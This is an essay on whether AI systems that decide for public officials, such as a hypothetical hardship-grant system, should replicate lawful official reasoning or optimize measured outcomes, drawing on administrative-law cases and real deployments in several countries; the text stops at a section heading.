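# Should AI that decides for public officials reproduce their reasoning or optimize outcomes?

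## The question and three ways to automate an official's decision

Officials make most of a government's decisions about individual people, such as who gets a benefit, a visa, a licence or a place in a care home. A statute gives the power to decide to a particular office-holder, such as a benefits officer, a minister or a judge, and usually sets some terms for its use. Governments now use software, and increasingly artificial intelligence (AI), for part of this work. Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, reports in his lecture *AI and Public Law* that 70% of government bodies in a 2024 survey by the UK's National Audit Office were piloting or planning to use AI. Often the software only helps the official, by summarising a file or finding a precedent. A *delegated AI* is an AI system that makes the decision itself, or whose output settles the matter in practice because nobody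 checks it carefully afterwards.

An invented statute makes the problem easier to see:

> A benefits officer may award a hardship grant to an applicant. The officer must consider the applicant's income, dependants and efforts to find work, and must not consider the applicant's nationality.

The word "may" leaves the officer a choice, so even a very poor applicant has no automatic right to the money. Income, dependants and job search are *relevant considerations*, which the law requires or permits an official to take into account. Nationality is an irrelevant consideration, which the law forbids an official to use. The statute contains no weights, such as how many children offset how much income, and no measure of success.

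South Africa has used automated vetting since 2020 to identify who qualifies for its Social Relief of Distress grant. The High Court found the system unconstitutional, and the government's appeal was still pending in August 2026, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explained in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

A system that takes over the officer's job could have one of two aims. Under *procedural fidelity*, it should weigh the factors a legitimate official would weigh, in the way that official should weigh them. Under *outcome optimization*, the agency specifies a measured result, and the system chooses whatever best achieves it.

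The two can disagree about the same person. Suppose a woman with two children and almost no income applies for a grant. She stopped looking for work in March to nurse her father. A conscientious officer might well give her the grant. A system built to maximise the number of applicants in work a year later might instead choose a single electrician who only needs the train fare to interviews. A system built to minimise evictions might put her at the top of the list. So "optimize outcomes" is also ambiguous until someone picks the outcome.

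Courts also care how an official reached a decision. In *judicial review*, a court checks whether an official made a decision lawfully, usually without remaking it. As Sales describes it, the judge typically leaves the merits alone and asks whether the process went wrong, whether the official stayed within the legal limits of the power, and whether the result fell outside the range of reasonable responses. Whether a decision is lawful therefore doesn't depend simply on whether its result was good.

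### Three forms of automation

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan sort automated decisions by where the decision rule comes from. People may have already written the rule down, a computer may infer it from people's past decisions, or a computer may derive it from data about what happened afterwards.

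One way to automate the decision is to code rules that people have already written. The benefits agency would first turn the statute into a policy with specific rules, such as an income below a set figure, a fixed number of points per dependant, and at least ten job applications in the past month. Programmers would then translate the policy into software. Machine learning has no obvious role in this approach. It makes decisions more consistent because the software treats identical forms identically.

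Translating the policy into software causes problems. If the policy leaves open whether an adult brother counts as a dependant, a programmer has to decide, and in doing so makes policy. The software can also consider only the information its designers included a field for. The woman nursing her father enters zero for job applications and has nowhere to explain why. (Barocas and his co-authors describe a real case from a system that assessed sick people for a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee.) An official who applied a policy that rigidly might be *fettering* their discretion, which means applying a rule so strictly that they don't exercise the choice the law gave them.

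Australia runs a system close to this model. Its Integrated Assessment Tool uses a rules-based algorithm to sort older people into funding levels for care, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. Home care has eight levels, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An assessor who thinks the result is clinically wrong has no legal authority to replace it. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct. The department defends standardization as a way to share limited money consistently.

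Experts scored how much support a person would need, given particular answers, and there is no public evidence that anyone checked those scores against how people fared, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. The software applies written rules, but those rules are partly derived from expert judgment, so the system is close to the next form.

**Learning to replicate past human judgments.** In this approach, the agency has officers who have decided cases for years but no full set of written rules. It collects, say, 40,000 old hardship files, each with the applicant's details and the officer's verdict, and trains a model to predict the verdict from the details. The model then decides each new application the way it estimates an officer would have. *Imitation learning* means training a system to produce the decisions that people made in recorded cases. A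 *model of the official* is a system trained this way that an agency uses in the officer's place.

Such a model can even out differences between strict and lenient officers. It can also reach the officers' answers using criteria no officer would defend. Barocas and his co-authors give the example of essay-grading software. Good essays tend to use sophisticated vocabulary, so a program that rewards long words will agree with teachers fairly often without checking whether the argument is coherent. A hardship model might similarly match officers' decisions by relying on postcodes, without assessing the hardship itself.

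Canada's immigration department uses this kind of learning in its visa work. Its machine-learning tools can scan large numbers of previously reviewed applications to determine how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one, according to the Government of Canada's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. For visitor visas, three models sort incoming files and automatically approve the eligibility portion of certain straightforward applications, according to the department's briefing note, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* states that an officer then assesses whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. The visitor-visa tool also includes rules that officers wrote, and systems that combine methods like this are probably more common than those that use only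 one.

**Learning a rule that predicts a target.** Barocas and his co-authors use the term *predictive optimization* for learning a decision rule from data to predict a future outcome about individuals, and then deciding by the prediction. The agency first chooses a *target*, the measured quantity that it trains the system to predict or increase, as a stand-in for the real goal. If the goal is to get people back on their feet, the target might be whether an applicant has a job twelve months later. The computer then works out from past applicants which details predict that result and how strongly, and the agency ranks new applicants by the resulting predictions.

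Nobody in this process decides how much weight to give an applicant's children. If past applicants with children were less likely to be in work a year later, the learned rule will score parents lower, although the legislature presumably listed dependants as a reason to help. If nationality predicts employment, the rule will use that too, unless the designers remove nationality and anything else in the file that reveals it. Officials who used to argue about criteria now argue mostly about what to measure. One attraction of this approach is that the choice of target is explicit, whereas the reasons behind a traditional policy can be hard to reconstruct.

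Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a machine-learning system that produces predictive risk scores to support child-welfare screening (Santoro, 2026, *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*). Santoro, a professor of management, argues that the decisive judgments in systems like this are made earlier, when people choose the objectives and data, and that a human who reviews the output at the end cannot easily revisit them.

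Medicare, the US federal health insurance scheme that mainly covers older people, is running a pilot called WISeR that combines procedural rules with a reward for an outcome. Since January 2026, patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson 2026) reports that private companies handle the reviews and that Medicare's administrators invited them to use AI. The companies must apply Medicare's existing coverage criteria, which is a procedural instruction, but they earn a share of the savings when a request fails those criteria (CMS, *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*). A licensed clinician has to review every denial, inaccurate reviewing cuts the company's pay, and a denial that a patient overturns on appeal earns nothing. Even so, within three months of the launch, CMS, which runs Medicare, had written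 to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The criteria and the payment formula give contractors two different aims, but do not by themselves determine what contractors train their software to do.

The three-way scheme leaves out *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding its actions according to a score. In the hardship case, the actions would be to award, refuse or ask for another document. The score might be the share of applicants in work a year later, or the marks that experienced officers give the system's written reasons. The training method therefore doesn't determine the aim. A designer can use reinforcement learning to reward close attention to the statute, and imitation learning can copy an unlawful habit.

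The scheme also has no separate category for giving a general-purpose language model the statute, the office guidance and the applicant's file and asking it for a reasoned decision, which an agency might well try first today. The model's developer has already trained it, by imitation on a vast amount of text and usually by reinforcement after that, so the agency inherits dispositions it did not choose. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier and the public-policy researcher Andrew Reddie raise this worry in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (2026). They point out that a small number of engineers in a handful of companies shape how each model tends to respond, and that government bodies are already adopting the products. They note that in March 2026 the Los Angeles Superior Court partnered with an AI company for help with research, analysis and drafting, among other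 things.

### Four meanings of "reproduce the official's reasoning"

People who want delegated AI to decide as an official would can mean at least four things. To see how they differ, suppose the hardship archive shows that, among applicants with the same income, dependants and record of job-hunting, officers gave the grant to 70% of citizens and 50% of foreign nationals.

The most modest meaning is *matching past verdicts*. To test for this, developers hold back some old files, run the system on them and count how often it agrees with the officer. A system that matches every verdict also reproduces the gap between 70% and 50%, and the test counts this as success. Matching verdicts is also the usual goal when a system learns from past judgments. Barocas and his co-authors note that designers want a similar set of decisions and don't necessarily try to recover the weight that officers gave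 each factor.

A different aim is *matching the factors and weights actually used*. This is hard because the officers' verdicts alone may not reveal them. If nearly every applicant in the archive with three children also had a very low income, a model that puts all the weight on income and one that puts it all on children will agree with the officers about equally often. The two models will disagree only when a better-off parent of three applies. Asking the officers may not reveal the weights either, because people cannot always explain how they reason. Expert systems, an older technique that tried to encode human reasoning explicitly, failed partly for this reason. A system that did match the officers' factors and weights would include nationality or something closely tied to it, since the officers evidently used one or the other.

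*Matching what a law-abiding official should weigh* gives the opposite result. The system would consider income, dependants and efforts to find work, and would ignore nationality. Its decisions would differ from archived ones wherever nationality influenced those, so a lower rate of agreement with past officers can be a sign that the system is working. This is the aim of procedural fidelity, but no agency keeps a file of correct decisions reached for the correct reasons against which to score a machine.

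Frazier and Reddie propose a different approach, *matching how the public would reason*, which they call "public reasoning fidelity". A panel of citizens, drawn by lot to mirror the relevant population, would study hypothetical cases with a common factual record and the competing arguments, then give a decision and reasons for each. AI models would get the same materials. When buying a model, governments would give significant preference to the one whose outcomes and reasoning came closest to the panel's. A model that reached the panel's answer for reasons the panel rejects would score lower. Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that this rewards similarity to the public rather than good reasoning, and that on polarised subjects there may be no single public view to match. Panel members might also think nationality should matter a great deal in deciding who gets a hardship grant, even though the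 statute forbids this. Frazier and Reddie accept that legal doctrine can justify a model's departure from what the public thinks.

Much of the disagreement over delegated AI comes from confusing these meanings. The objection that a machine trained on officials will copy their prejudices is strong against matching verdicts or actual weights, but much weaker against a system held to what the law allows. A vendor who reports 95% agreement with human officers has shown that the software usually reaches the same verdicts, but not that it considered job search at all or that the officers were deciding lawfully. People often cite evidence that officers are inconsistent as a reason not to imitate them, but that evidence doesn't establish what a careful and law-abiding officer would have weighed. For a public official, the answer has to come mainly from the statute and the courts that interpret it,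 because it can't be found in the records of officers' past decisions.

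## What the law requires an official to weigh

Statutes rarely list everything an official should consider. The invented hardship grant has an unusually clear list, but real applicants have debts, sick parents and other circumstances that such a list omits. Over several decades, courts have worked out how officials should treat factors the legislature left out. Judges made those rules for human officials. Some are easy to apply to a learned model, but a lawyer advising an agency would still have to guess how others apply.

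### Required, forbidden and optional considerations

The usual English statement of what an official must weigh is Lord Greene's judgment in *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). A council had let a cinema open on Sundays on condition that it admit no children under fifteen, and the owner challenged the condition and lost. Lord Greene said that an authority must consider the matters the relevant statute identifies, explicitly or by implication, and ignore those it excludes. The Oxford law professor Rebecca Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, recalls the judgment's example of a forbidden reason, a person's red hair.

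The law neither requires nor forbids an official to weigh most facts about a person. The UK's highest court recognised such optional matters in *Corner House* (2008), about a prosecutor who dropped a bribery investigation into an arms company, and again in *Friends of the Earth v Heathrow Airport* (2020). In the Heathrow case, it rejected Friends of the Earth's argument that a minister who backed a third runway had failed to take proper account of the Paris climate agreement. Lord Hodge and Lord Sales held in their joint judgment that an official who never thinks about an optional matter acts unlawfully only if the matter was so obviously important that no reasonable official would have left it out.

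The woman who stopped looking for work in March did so to nurse her father, but the hardship statute doesn't mention sick relatives. Its wording doesn't settle whether the officer must consider his illness. A court might hold that the officer must, because nobody can judge her "efforts to find work" without knowing why they stopped. Or it might hold that the officer may consider the illness but doesn't have to, and then an officer who overlooked it would probably have acted lawfully.

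Australian courts treat implied duties similarly. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986), the High Court of Australia held that a claimant must show that the official had a duty to consider the omitted matter. Where the statute doesn't list what the official must consider, a court will infer such a duty only from the Act's subject-matter, scope and purpose. The court also said that a minister can't read every paper and may rely on a departmental summary. But if the summary leaves out an important fact that the minister had to consider, the minister has failed to consider it. An officer who personally decides every hardship claim, but does so from machine-written summaries, runs the same risk.

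The closest American authority is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had scrapped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. The agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, and the Supreme Court held that its decision was arbitrary. An agency acts unlawfully if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignores an important aspect of the problem. American lawyers call review under this standard "hard look" review. *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) describes it as scrutiny of procedure and factual basis, in which the court doesn't substitute its own judgment for the agency's.

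Once an official has considered the right matters, the official normally decides how much weight to give each. In the leading English case, *Tesco v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1995), the minister gave very little weight to the supermarket's offer to pay for a new road, and the court held that he was entitled to. One hardship officer can therefore treat an applicant's three children as nearly decisive while a colleague treats them as a modest point in the applicant's favour, and both may have decided lawfully. A judge would intervene only if the result were irrational or some other rule applied. Williams's example of such a rule is the UK's equality duty, which requires public bodies to give due regard to eliminating discrimination and so limits their freedom in assigning weight.

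This freedom ought to help an agency that automates. A court would not normally strike down a scoring system because it gave six points per child when the judge would have given eight. But courts defer to an official's judgment about weight, and with a learned model it may be hard to find anyone who exercised that judgment. Sarid and Ben-Zvi point out in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that with some models nobody can tell which data points mattered or how much. Williams sees an opposite effect in simpler systems, where choices that an officer makes silently, perhaps without noticing, become explicit when someone has to write them into rules or label training data. This gives courts more to examine, and she expects them to defer less.

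### Proper purposes and open minds

An official can consider every required matter and still act unlawfully by using a power for the wrong purpose. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers in south-east England complained about the price they got for milk. The minister had discretion to send their complaint to a committee but refused, partly because he might have faced pressure to act on its findings. The House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the policy and objects of the Act that gave it to him, and that these did not include avoiding political embarrassment.

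*Padfield* bears directly on outcome optimization, because a system's target is a written purpose. If the agency trains its hardship model to minimise total spending over five years, that target looks unlawful even before the model decides any case, because the legislature created the grant to relieve hardship. A target of employment after twelve months is easier to defend. The duty to consider job search suggests that the legislature cared about work, but the duty to consider dependants suggests that it had other concerns too. A target that captures only one of the statute's purposes is open to legal challenge, and the omission matters more the better the system meets the target.

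The rule against fettering forbids officials to follow a policy so rigidly that they stop listening to applicants. In the leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the Board of Trade could subsidise industrial equipment but had a policy of refusing grants for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the policy, reasoning that a department that handles thousands of applications will naturally develop rules, and may apply them as long as it remains willing to hear from someone with something new to say. The Board had listened to British Oxygen's case before refusing the grant.

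The law allows officials to have policies and sometimes requires them to follow those policies. Sales cites an older warning that an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases", but he also describes a gradual movement in favour of consistent policies. In *Mandalia* (2015), for example, the Supreme Court held that a student visa applicant was entitled to have the Home Office apply its own internal policy, under which an officer should have asked him for a missing bank statement. Equal treatment is still not a free-standing ground of review in English law, but it is a generally desirable feature of good administration, and courts enforce it through other rules.

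How rigid a policy can be depends on the context. Williams describes a spectrum and places *EK (Ivory Coast)*, a 2014 immigration case, near the rigid end. A student's application failed after her college withdrew a document by mistake, and the Court of Appeal allowed the points-based system to operate more or less automatically. Williams notes that Sales, one of the judges, openly tried to balance fairness to the individual against the efficiency of the scheme, while his colleague Lord Justice Floyd took a different view. An agency defending an automated system would rely on cases like this one.

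### Who is allowed to decide

If a statute gives a power to a particular person, that person generally can't hand it to somebody else. Modern government would be impossible if courts applied this rule strictly to ministers. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a case about the wartime requisition of a factory, the Court of Appeal held that a senior civil servant may act in the minister's name. The law treats the result as the minister's own decision, and the minister remains answerable for it.

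It is uncertain whether *Carltona* covers software. Sales warns agencies not to assume that it does, or that a statutory power to delegate to another human extends to a machine. He thinks any public body considering automation should first ask whether it has the legal power to decide in this way. This question is serious when the human only supervises the system as a whole and takes no part in individual cases, but less so when an official actively uses AI as an aid.

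In Australia, the New South Wales Ombudsman's report *The new machinery of government* (2021) is firmer, stating that only a legal person can hold or receive a statutory function and that a machine isn't one. It accepts that the reasoning in *Carltona* might permit a machine to carry out parts of a task, but the official must keep control throughout. Because the principle is based on necessity, an agency can't invoke it merely because automation would be more efficient.

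Legislatures can remove the problem by expressly authorising automation. Daly, in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, cites provisions in the UK's Social Security Act 1998 and Canada's immigration legislation. He doubts how much they achieve, because an authorised system still has to satisfy the rest of administrative law. For example, a clause allowing a computer to decide hardship claims would not allow it to decide them by nationality. Germany's Administrative Procedures Act, Covilla explains, permits a fully automated decision only where a statute authorises it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment. The hardship grant would fail that test because the word "may" gives the official discretion. Spanish legislation contains no such exclusion, which Covilla reads as leaving room for automated discretion.

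Another question is whether a machine's output counts as a "decision" at all. In the best-known case, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72 in November 2014, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and Pintarich discussed the debt with an official. On 8 December he received a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January, which the letter described as including interest. He paid on time. The office later said it had never agreed to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it refused to cancel more than a small part.

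In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter to Pintarich that the official didn't read before it went out. He also wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much interest. All three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the letter naturally read as saying that payment would settle everything. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich, holding that no decision to cancel the interest had been made because nobody had gone through what the majority, as Daly quotes it, called "a mental process of reaching a conclusion".

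Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that a mental process generally precedes a decision, but pointed out that a person can decide without consciously thinking and that a decision can differ from what its maker intended. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) reports that he was also sceptical about applying the majority's test to automated "intelligent" systems, because complex decisions no longer always need a human mental process. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

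*Pintarich* is weaker authority on delegated AI than its fame suggests, because neither the template program nor any person assessed whether Pintarich deserved to have his interest cancelled. A system that reads an application, applies the statutory criteria and reaches a result has at least made an assessment. Taken literally, though, the majority's test would mean that a fully automated refusal was not a decision. That would be a perverse result for the applicant, because some rights to go to court depend on there being a decision to challenge. The NSW Ombudsman raises this danger and notes that its own power to investigate is safer, because it covers an agency's "conduct". *Deliberation and automation*, an academic reply to the case, argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision" in the Australian judicial review statute. Kerr's approach seems better for the same reason, and a government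 should be held to the official letters it sends.

### When the decider is a learned model

Suppose the agency has the legal power it needs and has trained a model on its hardship files. The model makes a recommendation on each 60-field application, and officers nearly always accept it. The older cases contain few direct answers to the questions that follow, so their implications are partly open to argument.

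An input to a statistical model may not be a consideration in the legal sense. An officer who considers income treats it as a reason for or against the grant, whereas a model uses a statistical association between income and the result. Williams gives the example of a marketing company's finding that HP Sauce was the top brand among people who had voted for Brexit. Suppose, absurdly, that a public authority were entitled to consider a person's Brexit vote. Could its system use sauce purchases instead? The prediction might be accurate, but people normally expect a consideration to have some causal connection with the point at issue. Williams doesn't think the present law of relevance is sophisticated enough to deal with this.

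The agency can include the number of dependants among its 60 inputs and still end up with a model in which changing that number never changes the result. It would be odd to say that such a system had considered dependants. A sensible minimum would be to vary the number of children in a range of realistic files, keeping everything else the same, and check whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the agency still has to show that it changes in a direction the statute supports, and the employment model that scores parents lower would fail that test.

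Williams argues that whether an officer may treat the recommendation itself as relevant depends on the system's quality, which can be measured in several ways that can give different results. To apply the numbers from her shape-sorting example to people, suppose 14 of 23 applicants should get the grant. The system recommends seven and is right about four of them.

| Measure | What it captures | Result |
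|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Deserving applicants whom the system recommended | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Specificity | Undeserving applicants whom the system rejected | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Precision | Recommendations that were correct | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Accuracy | All applicants whom the system classified correctly | 10 of 23 (43%) |

An agency mainly worried about wasting money would look at precision. An agency that took the purpose of a hardship grant seriously would worry that the system had missed ten of the 14 deserving people. No general rule identifies the right measure, and Williams thinks courts will have to work it out for each kind of decision.

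**Is a stand-in for nationality forbidden?** Deleting the nationality field probably achieves little, because the language in which someone completed the form, their years at a UK address and their transfers to banks abroad can together reveal nationality fairly well. A model trained on past decisions in which officers favoured citizens can therefore reproduce much of that preference.

A court reviewing a human officer's decision would ask whether she had used the form's language as a stand-in for nationality, but a model has no motive to uncover. A more promising approach is to test whether the field adds any information beyond nationality. The agency could look only at foreign nationals and check whether, among those with similar incomes, families and job searches, the form's language still helps predict hardship. If it doesn't, the field is only standing in for nationality, and it's hard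 to see why a court should tolerate it. A short employment record in the country is a harder case, because it may correlate strongly with nationality and also be real evidence about efforts to find work, which the officer must consider.

The administrative-law rule against bias may not cover a skewed AI system, because it traditionally concerns a decision-maker with a stake in the result or a closed mind. The NSW Ombudsman suggests that such a system may be unlawful because it relies on extraneous considerations or breaches discrimination law. It advises agencies that removing protected characteristics from the training data is not enough, and that they need to keep testing the system in use. The English Court of Appeal required similar checks under the equality duty in *Bridges* (2020), which Williams discusses. South Wales Police had used facial recognition software without finding out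 whether it was biased by race or sex. The supplier regarded its training data as commercially confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the police from their own duty to check. Officers reviewed every match before acting on it, but the court held that this was not enough either, because people also make mistakes and the duty concerned the process.

**Does a fixed weight fetter discretion?** A points system that gives everyone six points per child is a policy, and *British Oxygen* allows policies. Many learned models can vary the weight, giving children more when income is very low or less when another adult in the home is earning. But the formula as a whole stays fixed, and it can't make an exception in response to an applicant's arguments.

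An officer who applies a crude general rule but is willing to depart from it may give an applicant more individual attention than a model with 60 inputs. Williams makes this point with an example from cancer medicine. The drug vemurafenib works only on tumours with a particular mutation, so doctors test each patient for the mutation before prescribing it. Most government uses of prediction have no equivalent test. The system puts the applicant in a finely drawn group, and the agency treats her as if she were typical of it.

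Courts have been more willing to accept a score when officials use it as a starting point. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial tool's prediction of reoffending at sentencing, but not as the determining factor, and required them to explain what else supported the sentence. English courts have accepted formulas for allocating disability support, partly because councils treated the figures as provisional.

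The New South Wales revenue agency had discretion to recover unpaid fines by ordering banks to take money from debtors' accounts, and it automated the orders. Some people had their accounts emptied and couldn't pay for rent or groceries. They complained to the Ombudsman about the money, without knowing that the orders were automated. The agency later introduced a hardship policy and a minimum balance that its orders could not touch. The Ombudsman still doubted that the automated system was lawful, and a senior barrister's advice confirmed those doubts. Its general conclusion is that an agency probably can't fully automate a discretionary decision.

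A conventional model, like coded rules, can consider only the factors recorded in the fields on the form. Adding a field for caring responsibilities later doesn't immediately solve the problem, because the old files contain no examples from which the model could learn how the answer should affect a decision. Sales, citing the legal scholar Marion Oswald's 2018 article on algorithm-assisted decisions, says that some people will always have relevant circumstances that the algorithm wasn't trained on, and that the human decision-maker must not refuse to consider those circumstances.

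However, if caring for a parent is only an optional consideration, the reasoning in *Heathrow* suggests that omitting it is lawful unless the omission is irrational. Giving the applicant no way to raise it would be unlawful. An agency could meet that requirement with a free-text box and an officer who reads it and has the power to act.

A language model could read the box too, which weakens some of the older arguments. Much of the legal writing assumes that automated systems apply rigid criteria or a single statistical formula. Sales says that courts are conscious of these limits, and cites Jennifer Cobbe's *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019) when he suggests that courts may find such systems inappropriate for decisions that need case-by-case discretion. That description fits a points engine better than a model that can take in a three-page letter about a dying father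 and explain how it bears on the statutory test. Sales also remarks that AI is not well adapted "certainly at the moment" to evaluative judgments such as whether someone is of good character. Such claims depend on the technology and can go out of date quickly, unlike the argument that the legislature gave the discretion to the officer alone.

### Lord Sales's advice to the courts

Sales gave his lecture in November 2025 to the UK government's lawyers, who will have to defend these systems. The lecture isn't binding, but he sits on the court that would hear the final appeal. He expects existing doctrine to be adequate if judges develop it case by case, and he doesn't want them to destroy the speed and efficiency that make automation attractive. Where a statute gives an official discretion, he thinks it may be unlawful to use a system that the official does not oversee. AI might then be limited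 to a supporting role, such as flagging cases for closer attention.

Oversight has to be real, and Sales would expect the official to have considered all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the result. He worries about "judgmental atrophy", in which people lose the habit of disagreeing with the machine. Williams makes a similar point about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

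When a claimant argues that an automated process considered the wrong things, Sales recommends that the court examine whether the human decision-maker thought about four matters. He takes them from Oswald's article. Applied to the hardship grant, they would work roughly like this:

- The relevance of the inputs, including whether each has an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose. Income passes easily. The make of the applicant's phone would need a very good explanation.
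- The system's performance and accuracy in live use. A vendor's test on old files isn't enough if the applicants have changed since a local factory closed.
- The importance of factors outside the algorithm. The officer should have asked whether anything in this application, such as the father's illness, mattered and had no field.
- The uncertainty about cause and effect. If people with recent training courses find work more often, the officer should know whether the courses help or whether motivated people sign up for them.

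The list is useful partly because an agency can prepare for it. It is also demanding, because a benefits officer with forty files a day can't investigate causal uncertainty in each one. Somebody would have to do most of this work for the whole system and give officers the results in a usable form. The list is also premised on a human decision-maker, so it offers a court very little guidance when there isn't one.

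Sales also notes that Parliament usually wasn't thinking about machines when it listed the factors an official should weigh. Courts treat an Act as "always speaking" and apply it to new circumstances, so they will have to ask why Parliament listed those factors. If the aim was consistent outcomes, a system that uses the same factors as inputs may raise no difficulty. If the list reflected fairness, dignity or morality, he doubts that a machine would treat the factors as relevant in the sense Parliament intended.

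The hardship statute could be read either way. "Income" and "dependants" seem meant to make officers in different towns treat similar families alike, but "efforts to find work" requires a judgment about whether someone has done what could reasonably be expected of her. Sales argues that models which predict from past behaviour can fail to respect people as moral agents who are able to change. He wants humans to remain as "safety-valves" for unusual cases, and mentions welfare as an area where this may be especially important. His question can have different answers for different parts of a statute, so an agency might reasonably automate its assessment of income and leave the judgment about effort to an officer.

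### Where the law looks at results

Most of this doctrine supports procedural fidelity because it concerns how someone reached a decision. So does the duty to give reasons, which affects whether people can challenge a decision. But accuracy and consequences also matter in law.

Accuracy matters most when a power depends on a fact. If the hardship statute applied only to people living in the district, the officer would have to get the applicant's address right before exercising any discretion. An automated check that made fewer mistakes than officers would be better by the law's own standards. Williams sees no inherent reason for machine learning to be less accurate than people at such tasks. She adds that its errors need closer monitoring, because a single flaw can affect far more people than one careless officer could.

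Some discretionary decisions depend more on prediction than others. Covilla argues that AI is suitable where exercising discretion largely means finding correlations and making predictions, as when a health authority decides which fruit sellers to inspect. An inspector who chooses by hunch is already predicting, so there is no obvious reason to defer to that hunch if inspections chosen by a model find more rotten fruit. But even a perfect forecast of two families' futures wouldn't settle which of them should get the last hardship grant in the budget.

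Courts can strike down a decision because it doesn't work. Williams cites cases in which judges rejected measures because they were "not rationally capable" of achieving their aim or did more harm than good. She suggests using the same principle to challenge systems that create the problem they predict. For example, if a high risk score leads to a prison sentence, and prison makes the offender more likely to reoffend, the system helps cause the reoffending it predicts.

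The agency can therefore lawfully use evidence about outcomes in the hardship scheme. If it learned that small early grants prevented evictions and large late ones did not, it could change its policy and tell officers to give more weight to urgency. But it could not use the same evidence to stop considering dependants, even if they turned out to have little bearing on outcomes.

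## The case for reproducing the official's reasoning

Supporters of procedural fidelity think these legal rules exist for good reasons, and that most of those reasons still apply when software does the officer's work. They therefore don't want agencies to treat the rules as an obstacle and do the minimum to comply before pursuing good results.

### The legislature authorized a kind of judgment

The hardship statute requires an officer to consider three things about each applicant, ignore a fourth, and decide. The legislature could have told the agency to minimise evictions instead. On this view, the legislature chose a way of deciding as well as a purpose, so an agency that replaces that procedure with a target is rewriting the statute, which it has no authority to do even if the results are good.

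Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, defend the general principle that being able to make better decisions doesn't give someone the right to make them. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they separate who may exercise a power from how they should exercise it and for what ends. Their example is a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. You care about her and have an excellent investment record, so you would make better decisions about her money than she does, but you still have no right to make them. Similarly, if a hardship system cut evictions by a fifth, that would be strong evidence that it was good at preventing them, but no evidence that anyone had authorized the agency to award grants on that basis.

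Abiri (2026) similarly argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that social media platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but many of them still asked why a few companies should set the rules. Abiri focuses on whether the public accepts power as rightful, while Stone and Mittelstadt ask whether it actually is and warn that the public can be wrong.

The friend example is also a problem for fidelity, because it applies even to a perfect copy. Even if you would invest your friend's money exactly as she would, you still can't help yourself to her bank account. Similarly, a system that reasons just like the official is still not the official, so the agency needs legal power to automate whether the system reproduces the official's reasoning or optimizes outcomes. Fidelity does have a comparative advantage. Stone and Mittelstadt think automation needs fresh justification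 when it changes who holds a power or what kind of power they hold, and a system that keeps the statute's way of deciding changes less, though it still changes something. In their example, a tool for predicting reoffending called COMPAS gave the private company Northpointe influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. A contractor that trains a model of the official also gains some influence over the official's decisions.

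### Several values and one target

The target an AI optimizes has to include everything the agency cares about. Barocas and his colleagues give the example of college admissions, where a college may want academic promise, leadership, athletic ability, unusual experience and some attention to need. The usual solution is a weighted sum of several measures, which they say quickly becomes unwieldy and rarely gets much debate.

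For the hardship grant, the designers might give a weight of 0.5 to being housed a year later, 0.3 to being in work and 0.2 to the children's school attendance. With those weights, raising someone's chance of being housed by 10 percentage points counts as much as raising their chance of work by about 17, and this holds for every applicant. An officer could treat work as nearly irrelevant for the woman nursing her father, and as central for a healthy 25-year-old who hasn't applied for any jobs. Designers could add exceptions to the formula, but they would then be coding the officer's judgment by hand.

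Some considerations concern what an applicant has already done rather than future outcomes. The legislature may have included "efforts to find work" because it thought people who try deserve help. Whether an applicant found a job within the next twelve months doesn't show whether she deserved the grant.

This argument has limits, because an officer who claims to balance many values may be responding to tidy handwriting, while explicit weights at least give critics something to challenge. The argument is also much weaker for decisions where nearly everyone agrees on what success means, such as finding the rotten fruit in a market. The hardship grant isn't like that, because its list mixes need, family responsibility and conduct.

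### Familiar reasoning and responsible officials

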